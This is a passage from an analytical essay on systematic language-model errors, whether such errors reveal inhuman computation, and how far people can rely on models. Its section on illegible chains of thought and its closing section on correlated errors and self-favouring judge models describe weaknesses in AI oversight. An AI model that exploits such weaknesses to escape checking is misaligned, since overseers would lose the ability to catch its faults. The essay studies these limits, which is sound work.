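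With real facts, larger models have a much milder form of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked for the part of each fact that came later in the original passage (a direct question) and for the part that came earlier (a reverse question). Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, both without reasoning. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

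GPT-5 probably read many of these facts in both orders, so this is not a controlled test of reversal. The selection may also exaggerate the gap, because the two percentages cover only facts whose later part the model could supply in the original context, and the direct question asks for that same part.

The real questions also contain more clues than the invented ones. One asks which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't recall the answer could go through famous bands, checking where each one started, and would soon reach Oasis. A question about an obscure person's child doesn't give the model a short list of candidates to check.

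Calderon and colleagues found that the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones when the models could choose from a list. They take this as evidence that models know the association in both directions. But as with the invented celebrities, a model could choose correctly by checking each option in the direction it had learned.

Size mainly helped models store facts. The share of facts that a model couldn't reproduce even in their original context fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. The share that a model could reproduce but not recall when questioned tended to rise with size. Part of that rise was inevitable, since the smallest model had stored too few facts to have many such failures.

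Changes to the training task, such as masked training, deal with the cause more directly than either size or reasoning.

### Layout and order

Larger models aren't always less sensitive to layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of two Llama 2 chat models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The larger model was more accurate on average, but its accuracy varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points compared with 13.3 for the smaller one. With its worst prompt, the larger model scored 9.38%, about 45 points below its best.

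*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that larger models can be either less or more sensitive to the format of questions about images. Variation across formats fell from 7.1 points in the small version of Qwen2.5-VL to 2.6 in the large one, but rose from 3.9 to 5.9 in Gemma 3. GPT-5.2 models also varied considerably across formats.

The newest commercial models seem steadier in some respects. In *Brittlebench*, quotation marks and line breaks around a question harmed Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 much less than Llama 3.1 8B. But those models differ in both training and size, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference. Training can also create a dependence on layout. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models became much less accurate at mathematics when the prompt departed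 from the template they had trained on.

Reasoning can increase the effect of option order on questions with no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated the position bias of four small models in economic choices, where zero means no bias. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model now favoured the other position. Reasoning also tended to make the choices less random, which may have enlarged some of these estimates.

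Reasoning models that act as judges can also be biased by the order of the options. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that they favoured the last option, but much less on questions of fact than on questions of preference. This fits the earlier evidence that order matters most when a model is unsure. The paper suggests that the models treat the last option as the conclusion of a line of reasoning. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a similar bias, so training for reasoning is probably not the only cause.

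A more direct remedy would be to train models on the same question in several forms. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) studies this approach with multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions.

### Unreadable chains of thought

Some reasoning models also make a new kind of error, inserting out-of-place phrases into their chains of thought. Samples apparently from OpenAI's o3 contain phrases such as "Now overshadow" and "But the illusions of" in the middle of an ordinary plan for writing code. People who compared samples online reported the same strange words in GPT-5, but not in DeepSeek or Qwen models. These are informal observations of a few samples, and nobody in those discussions measured how common the words are.

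Reinforcement learning could produce such text, because it rewards the final answer and doesn't require the steps to be readable. The strange words may have no effect and remain only because they happened to appear in successful chains, or they may affect what the model writes next. Researchers could test this as they tested gibberish prompts, by deleting or replacing the words and checking whether the answer changes. An unreadable chain isn't an error if the answer is right, but it makes it harder to tell how the model reached that answer.

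### The failures compared

The table gives the date of the latest relevant test or publication for each failure, though some of the newer tests covered only part of the failure.

| Failure | Larger or stronger models | Written reasoning | Changed training or input | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact in reverse | Store more facts, but a gap remains | Helps if the model can guess the name | Putting the fact in the prompt removes the failure; masked training reduces it | 2026 |
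| Counting letters | Often better, but uneven | Nearly removes errors in short words; many models fail on long texts | Separating the letters helps little | 2026 |
| Adding long numbers | GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5 | Helps if the model regroups the digits | Commas remove most errors | 2024 |
| Comparing and subtracting decimals | No clear comparison | Helped GPT-5 in an informal test | Adding a final zero helped in one trial | August 2025 |
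| Giving an improbable answer | Accuracy improves, but the effect remains | Reduces errors, but o1 is still affected | Running a program avoids it | 2024; small test in February 2025 |
| Changes of layout | No steady benefit from size alone | Little direct evidence | More flexible scoring removes part of the effect | 2026 |
| Order of options | Stronger models often change fewer answers | Mixed; can increase bias on questions of preference | Scoring each option separately removes it | 2026 |
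| Order of premises | No clear comparison | Errors occur in written proofs | Listing rules in the order of the proof helps | 2024 |
| Glitch tokens | Found in small and large models | DeepSeek-R1 is still affected | Training the tokenizer and model on the same text leaves fewer | January 2025 |
| Gibberish prompts | Strings made for a small model also work on larger ones | No direct test found | Changing one token often breaks the string | 2025 |

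## Whether an inhuman error shows an inhuman computation

When a machine makes an error that no person would make, people often conclude that its correct answers can't have come about in a human way either. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes this reaction to image classifiers that mistake an orange for a power drill. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

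1. A language model makes a certain error systematically.
2. Competent people do not make it.
3. The best explanation of the error is a feature of the process that also produces the model's correct answers.
4. Human thought lacks that feature.

So the model's correct answers come from a process unlike human thought.

Premise 3 is needed because an error can have a cause unrelated to how the correct answers are produced. A pianist who leaves out every C sharp makes a systematic error that other pianists don't, but if those keys on her piano are stuck, the error is not evidence about how she reads music.

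### Failing a test without lacking the ability

An error in a test can come from the way the researcher asks the question. Firestone describes an experiment in which babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them. So when babies drop their toys, the cause may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

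Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence so that the terms apply to models too. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call it "auxiliary oversight" when someone mistakenly assumes that failing a test always shows a lack of competence.

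Hu and Frank asked models which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and these often showed better knowledge of grammar than the models' answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can tell that someone holds a false belief. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

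A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

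Almost any system would count as competent under "ideal conditions" if those conditions could include enough help. Millière and Rathkopf limit the phrase by not counting a failure against a system's competence when the cause lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. But premise 3 raises the question of where the cause lies, so calling an error "mere performance" can't settle the argument by itself.

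Premise 1 is clearly false only when the model hasn't made the error, for example when a rigid scoring program rejects a correct answer because of its phrasing.

### Giving people and models a fair comparison

Some comparisons give people advantages that the models don't get. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

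Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues gave image classifiers a simulated human retina, then looked for changes to pictures that would make the classifiers mistake a cat for a dog. The changes that worked added doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog. Zhou and Firestone gave people a machine's limit by making them choose among a classifier's labels.

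Adapting the task to image networks removed another apparent difference between them and people. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. The networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, but in those tests the pieces had been chosen by testing people. When other researchers chose pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

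Fair testing can also confirm a difference. Nine image networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone sees no unfair obstacle that would explain this, and compares it to the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee that people raised with sign language because chimpanzees can't produce human speech. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar. (The networks are several years old, and the result doesn't cover language models.)

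A comparison can also be unfair because it overrates people, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that critics examine a machine's performance closely but seldom question the human performance they compare it with. *Language Models as Models of Language* proposes treating the two consistently. Researchers who excuse people's slips as performance errors may have to excuse some of a model's, and if they count a model's slips, they should also count people's.

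People's slips can be large. In one of Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People correctly said 79% of the time that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said so when the scenario mentioned stew instead. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number.

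Such results refute premise 2 only if the models' error is the same as the human one. *CogBattery* included the Stroop task, in which people are slower or less accurate at naming the colour a word is shown in when the word names a different colour. The models showed much more of this interference than people did, and larger models were not consistently closer to people across the tests.

### A reader who receives numbers

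Imagine a woman, Nora, who has never seen or heard a word. Since her birth, an interpreter has given her a number for each word that other people write or say, and has turned the numbers she replies with into words. She has learned what the numbers mean and can discuss a lease or find a contradiction in a witness's statement. When somebody asks her how many r's are in "strawberry", the word reaches her as a single number, and she guesses two.

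Nora regularly makes this kind of error, and people who can see the letters don't. But the interpreter causes it, so it isn't evidence that she understands leases in an unusual way. Her case satisfies the first two premises but not the third.

Language models aren't quite in Nora's position, because they learn a lot about spelling. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 one-token words, the models got 99.8% and 99.9% right, respectively. Suppose that Nora has also memorised the spellings and still says two. The interpreter is then a poor explanation for her error, and the obvious next step is to give her a pencil. If she now counts correctly, her difficulty was keeping a running total in her head, a limit that people share even if theirs is less severe.

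In the story, Nora could learn what her numbers mean by living among the things they stand for, while a text-only language model has to learn from the way numbers follow one another. This may be a deep difference, but the miscounted r's are not evidence for it, since Nora makes the same error.

The fault may instead arise late in the computation. For example, disputed evidence suggests that a model's last layers suppress a correct letter count. Millière and Rathkopf give a clearer example from small transformers that learned clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The networks had developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier still interfered with it on new problems. Accuracy on those problems improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Before then, anyone judging the networks only by their errors would have concluded that they had no general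 method.

One way to test premise 3 is to remove the feature suspected of causing the error. If the error disappears and the correct answers remain, the process behind the correct answers didn't need that feature. If accuracy falls as well, the feature probably contributes to both the error and the correct answers.

Studdiford and Lupyan ran a similar experiment. They identified attention heads that respond to the content of a scenario, such as whether it mentions a painting or a mountain, and others that respond to its structure, such as whether the painting is north or south of Ali. The models' answers were less accurate and less like people's with the content heads switched off than with the structure heads switched off. So the heads that made the models err as people do also contributed to correct answers, as premise 3 requires. But people make these errors too, so premise 2 is false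 here and the argument still fails.

### Marr's three levels

Whether human thought lacks a feature depends on the level at which one describes that thought. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three such levels for any system that processes information, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. For bird flight, these levels correspond to aerodynamics, a species' way of flapping or soaring, and its muscles, bones and feathers.

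The sum 36 + 59 shows how two processes can match at one level and differ at another.

| Level | Person with a pencil | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Finds the sum, 95 | Finds the sum, 95 |
| Algorithmic | Adds the units, carries 1, adds the tens | Works out the rough size and the last digit in parallel, then combines them |
| Implementation | Brain, hand and paper | Activations computed on chips |

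At the implementation level, premise 4 is true of every language model and every answer, so the error adds nothing. At the computational level, it is often false, because a person and a model may both be finding the sum. The dispute is therefore mostly about the algorithmic level, where researchers have much less direct evidence about people than about models. They can copy activations from one run of a model into another, but they have to infer a person's mental steps largely from reaction times and patterns of errors.

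People who have to take in several coloured shapes at once may misremember a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. Models that process both images and text make similar mistakes when describing several objects. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models both process the objects in parallel, using the same representations of colour and shape for every object. If this reasoning is sound, an error that only people or only models make is some evidence that the two process information differently.

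Whether or not an error looks human, it is weak evidence about the computation that produced it, because similar errors can have different causes. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) compared people who had lost language abilities after a stroke with models that researchers had deliberately damaged. Both sometimes gave no answer. The patients often had trouble finding a word or its sounds while still trying to do the task. The models often failed to answer only after extreme damage, when text generation as a whole may have broken down.

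Models can also resemble people overall but differ in detail. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represented wrong answers to grid puzzles as small programs and sorted the programs into seven categories. The models' errors fell into the categories in much the same proportions as people's, but the order of the examples affected models less, and less consistently. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, people who got one digit of a sequence wrong also got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. The figure for models was 56.1% with one way of handling memory and 94.1% with another, so the difference from people was partly due to the memory method.

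Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are hard to separate in a neural network. The network has no program that can be read separately from its weights, so a description of its algorithm is always partly a description of its implementation.

### A man who recalls facts only in the order he heard them

Suppose Tomas hears that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. The next day he can say what Barrington directed, but he can't recall who directed *A Journey Through Time*. If he has the sentence in front of him, he can answer both questions immediately.

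Unlike Nora's error, Tomas's comes from the same process as his correct answers, because he uses the same memory for both questions. Premise 3 is true of him, but only for answers he has to recall. His memory is no reason to think he reasons strangely about a contract he is reading. The same limit applies to language models, which reverse a fact easily when it is in the context.

Premise 4 is weaker, because ordinary people also recall sequences such as the alphabet better forwards than backwards. They may also store some meaningful pairs as two separate links. Tomas's memory could therefore be an extreme case of something everyone has.

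A further test would be to tell Tomas on Friday that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Samuel Reed. Most people who remembered the earlier sentence would object. But the film's title doesn't bring Barrington to mind for Tomas, so he may accept the new claim and still believe that Barrington directed the film. His condition would then allow him to hold contradictory beliefs, as well as affecting his quiz answers.

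Researchers could run the same test on a model by fine-tuning it on both sentences. If the model stores the two directions separately, it should name Reed when asked about the film and still credit the film to Barrington when asked about her. If it stores a single fact, the second sentence should change both answers.

### Errors as traces of the training task

McCoy, Griffiths and their colleagues give the strongest reasons to think that some errors show how a model gets its correct answers. They compare a model's errors to back pain in people. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so standing upright strains the spine. Because the same spine holds the body up, the pain is evidence of how people stand as well as of what goes wrong.

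A language model that decodes a cipher is likewise a text predictor put to another use. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from this before running the tests, which is better evidence for a cause than an explanation devised after seeing the error.

McCoy and colleagues also have evidence about correct answers. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32 to get 622.4. Asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 applied it significantly better when the prompt mentioned this. Its success on the common formula therefore seems to have depended partly on the formula's presence in its training data. In their later study of o1, which was trained for reasoning, scores were higher but the patterns were similar.

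The temperature example is weaker evidence of an inhuman computation than it seems, because familiar settings help people too, as in the card puzzle about the drinking age. A person who knows the temperature formula might also apply it more reliably than an arbitrary formula.

McCoy and colleagues point out that their analysis is at Marr's computational level. They identify the problem the model was trained to solve and don't claim to know which steps it takes. A system trained to predict text might have learned a general way to decode ciphers, with a preference for probable words interfering only at the end. The evidence makes premise 3 more plausible, but concluding that the model's process is unlike a human's requires further evidence about its algorithm.

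### The bias of treating human methods as the only real ones

People who accept the argument sometimes also conclude that the model lacks the ability altogether. Millière and Rathkopf object to that further conclusion. They define "mechanistic chauvinism" as the assumption that a model's solution to a task can't be general if it differs from the way people solve it.

Suppose one model has memorised a huge table of sums, and another has learned an algorithm that works for any two numbers but that no person would use. The second model can add, even though its method is strange, while the first can't add numbers missing from its table. On this view, competence depends on how general and flexible the computation is, and similarity to human thought matters only as a guide to where to look.

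One objection is that human thought is the proper standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from text people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a reasonable place to begin, but shouldn't be required of every system. If being made of brain cells were part of the definition of an ability, no experiment could show that a computer had it. This reply works well against requirements about physical implementation, but it leaves open how similar two algorithms must be to count as the same ability.

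GPT-4 could decode most sentences whose letters had been shifted three places in the alphabet, but almost none whose letters had been shifted two. This looks more like the use of a memorised table than of a general algorithm. But GPT-4 may have had a general method that it couldn't carry out in a single pass. It did much better when it wrote out the steps, which gives some support to this explanation.

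The two positions overlap. McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system instead of testing them as if they were people, and Millière and Rathkopf also want to study them on their own terms. Millière and Rathkopf could accept that a model's correct answers come from a process unlike a human's and still say that the model is competent. The remaining dispute is an empirical one about whether, on each task, the model has a general method that something obstructs or has no general method.

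### The weakest premise for each failure

The premises are not equally weak for every failure. The table gives the one that the evidence supports least in each case.

| Failure | Weakest premise | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact in reverse | Human thought lacks the feature | People's memory for sequences also favours one direction |
| Counting letters | The same process gives the correct answers | Hidden letters and the lack of written steps explain much of the error |
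| Adding long numbers | The same process gives the correct answers | Commas change how the tokenizer splits the numbers and remove most errors |
| Comparing decimals | The error is systematic | Researchers tested few pairs, and a new layout changed the answer |
| Missing an improbable answer | Human thought lacks the feature | People also read improbable text as something more likely |
| Changes of layout | The error is systematic | Rigid scoring produced much of the measured effect |
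| Order of options | The same process gives the correct answers | Order mostly changes answers that the model is unsure of |
| Order of premises | People do not make the error | People also find some orders harder, and nobody gave them the same problems |
| Glitch tokens | The same process gives the correct answers | The error needs a token that training hardly touched |
| Gibberish prompts | People do not make the error | A program designed the strings for models, and people can sometimes pick out the cues |

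Some of these judgements could go either way. When GPT-3.5 made mistakes in sums written with commas, the errors were at token boundaries, which suggests that the tokens also affect how it computes the sums it gets right. The effect of option order is stronger evidence of an inhuman computation when reordering the options changes an answer the model had given with high confidence.

The argument that an inhuman error shows an inhuman computation is strongest for errors with reversed facts and improbable answers, because the suspected cause of both is the training that also produced the model's correct answers. Even so, errors with reversed facts support a conclusion only about how the model recalls facts from its weights, and errors with improbable answers only about how it chooses words when the evidence leaves it uncertain.

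An experiment could directly test premise 4, the weak one, for improbable answers. Researchers could give people a printed alphabet and ask them to decode the same ordinary and shuffled sentences from rot-13, once with plenty of time and once in a hurry. If the accuracy of people in a hurry differed between ordinary and shuffled sentences as much as GPT-4's did, the model's bias would look like an ordinary human bias under time pressure. If their errors hardly depended on how probable the sentence was, premise 4 would be much stronger.

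## What these errors mean for relying on models that imitate people

Someone who relies on a language model needs to foresee when it will fail, however it works internally. People predict each other's failures mostly by knowing which abilities go together. A client who has seen a translator handle a difficult lease will expect her to copy the tenant's name correctly. But GPT-4 could usually decode a cipher that shifted letters by three places and hardly ever one that shifted them by two, and experience with people does not prepare a user for that.

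### Cognitive emulation

One proposal is to build systems that fail in familiar ways. *Cognitive Emulation*, published by the AI company Conjecture in February 2023, describes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The aim is an AI whose limits a careful user can know beforehand. Conjecture does not claim that such a system would be safe to leave unsupervised.

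Conjecture proposes emulating human reasoning, not neurons. A step may run on a neural network or on ordinary code if its results match what a human mind would logically do and the emulation does not "leak", meaning that there is no unexplained behaviour in the background. Conjecture compares this with the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default but lets programmers mark a section as unsafe, so that readers of the code know where the protection stops. It says developers should likewise track "Magic", its term for computation that works although nobody understands how. A later page by Conjecture recommends building systems from components and using language models sparingly, each trained for a specific, predictable task.

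Imitating human text does not meet this aim, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, however it does so. In Conjecture's terms, the result is mostly Magic. The company points out that people were still discovering new abilities and unexplained failures in GPT-3 long after its release. By this standard, ChatGPT leaked when it was asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and answered "distribute".

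Leahy and Alfour (2024), writing for Conjecture in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, also complain that developers of neural networks can only run the whole model on a set of questions, and that fixing one result often spoils another. Engineers, by contrast, can predict how a bridge will behave before they build it, and programmers can test each part of a program separately.

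Conjecture suggests a test for whether a system is a real emulation: it should be able to replace the people in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. A successful swap in ordinary work would be weak evidence, though, because many inhuman errors appear only under unusual conditions. The evidence would be stronger if the developers predicted from the design what the system could not do and how it would fail, and outsiders then tested those predictions with questions that have improbable answers, reversed questions and odd layouts. The outsiders could also give people the same questions and measure error consistency.

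The 2023 post *Cognitive Emulation* describes no working system to test, and Conjecture deliberately withheld most technical details. One commenter called the post a wish, not a research agenda. Another objected that people are hard to interpret and easy to mislead. That objection is only partly fair, since Conjecture claims only that people know roughly where human thinking works and where it fails. That knowledge would be less useful if thousands of copies of such a system ran at many times human speed.

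### Inhuman errors with known limits

A model may not need to fail as people do if its users know when and how often it fails. A simple pocket calculator may show 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3, which no person would write, but accountants still manage well with it. A developer who knows that a model has trouble with long numbers can add commas to them or pass the sum to a program.

A tester can also put an upper limit on the error rate without knowing what causes the errors. Suppose a firm picks 300 invoices at random and a model reads all of them correctly. If the model misread 1% of such invoices, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the firm can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. For n cases without an error, the limit is about 3/n. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how people interpret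 exam scores but accepts this kind of inference. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source.

The limit applies only to invoices like the ones in the sample, so a new supplier with an unusual layout could invalidate it. It also does not show how the errors are distributed, and an error rate of 1% may be unacceptable if all the errors affect one customer. Still, I think the reply is sound for a narrow job that a firm repeats thousands of times and can check cheaply. It is weaker for a general assistant, because users choose the questions based on what they believe the model can do.

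### Guessing what else a model can do

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these beliefs. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

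For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers weighted the survey towards pairs that were likely to change it. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could usually predict which pairs would change someone's estimate. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first question had been answered correctly.

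These habits can mislead people. In one problem, Alice, Bob and Claire swap positions in a football team, and Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where Claire ended up. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model could solve a nearly identical problem about Alice, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a stronger model can therefore do worse in practice. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. If the same user decides the second model is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

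To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight of them with people's expectations. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will be correct. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

They divided the total by its maximum, so that perfect expectations would score 1. A larger α gives more weight to questions the model gets wrong. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model when b is above 50%, and an α of 99 represents one who requires b to be above 99%. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst score at 50% (0.466) and the best at 99% (0.392).

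Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. The evidence for this is thin. When α is 99, the score is almost exactly 1 minus people's average belief that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. That average was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, so people overrated the two models to nearly the same degree. A user who requires 99% confidence would not rely on an answer they were only about 60% sure of. The comparison also used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, and all the models are now old. The study is better evidence that people generalise in consistent ways than that stronger models mislead them more.

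### Exams made for people

Examiners also generalise from a candidate's answers to a few questions to what else the candidate would get right. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

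Their argument can be stated exactly. Call any rule for sorting examples into valid and invalid ones an interpretation of a concept. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

f in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f*

A person who answers every question in S correctly must then have understood the concept. The same conclusion follows for a model if every way it could interpret the concept is also a way people could. A model that can misunderstand the concept in some other way might answer those questions correctly and still fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

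To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example under certain constraints, and as often when editing one. When they had to say whether something was an example, about 27% of their answers were wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

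The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to classify it. Inconsistency averaged 0.22 on the same scale and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. When a model contradicts itself this often, a consistent misunderstanding of the concept cannot be the whole explanation.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not report how people did on the same tasks. They give examples of failures that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. But economics teachers often see students who can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and not apply it, so a correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding even in people. The researchers partly addressed this by requiring several correct classifications, as well as a correct definition, before they counted a concept as understood. Under this stricter requirement, the models'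 later answers were only modestly better.

The argument about exams does not depend on these percentages. The argument is that anyone who infers from a model's score on a medical exam that it would do well with patients has the burden of showing that its misunderstandings resemble a student's. Without that evidence, the score supports only a prediction about more questions of the same kind.

### Using one model to check another

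Developers often try to catch a model's errors by having a second model check its work. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail on the same items. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a set of 1,000. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is 10 faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second checker catches nothing new and 100 faults get through. For two checkers with the same miss rate m and an error consistency of κ,

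share that both miss = m² + κm(1 − m)

With m at 0.1 and κ at 0.5, this is 5.5%, or 55 faults.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that different models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

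| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did models that were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. These figures do not give the share of questions that both models get wrong, so they cannot be used in the formula for the two checkers. Random choice is also a low standard, because people and models both find some wrong options more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement on wrong answers, since two good models could both choose the right answer and be marked wrong.

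Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random and independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to more firms helped them much less than independent judgements would have.

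Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models with an extension of error consistency. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives every option. If one model gives two options 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The measure then corrects for chance, as error consistency does.

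Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Much of this was because the more similar models were also more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

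Among the 130 models that Goel and colleagues compared, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Their measure covers only multiple-choice questions, so errors in long written answers may overlap more or less.

A checker that makes more errors can be more useful if its errors differ from those of the model it checks. Suppose the first model misses 10% of the faults. A person who misses 20%, independently of the model, would leave 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, undetected. A second model that misses only 10%, but has an error consistency of 0.5 with the first, would leave 5.5%. Errors that people don't make can help here, because a person who sees "blueberrby" notices the extra b at once. A wrong name given in answer to a reversed question is harder to spot,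 since it looks like any other name. Cognitive emulation therefore has a drawback that its critics could press further. People would find it easier to predict where such a system fails, but it would also tend to miss the same things as the people who check its work.
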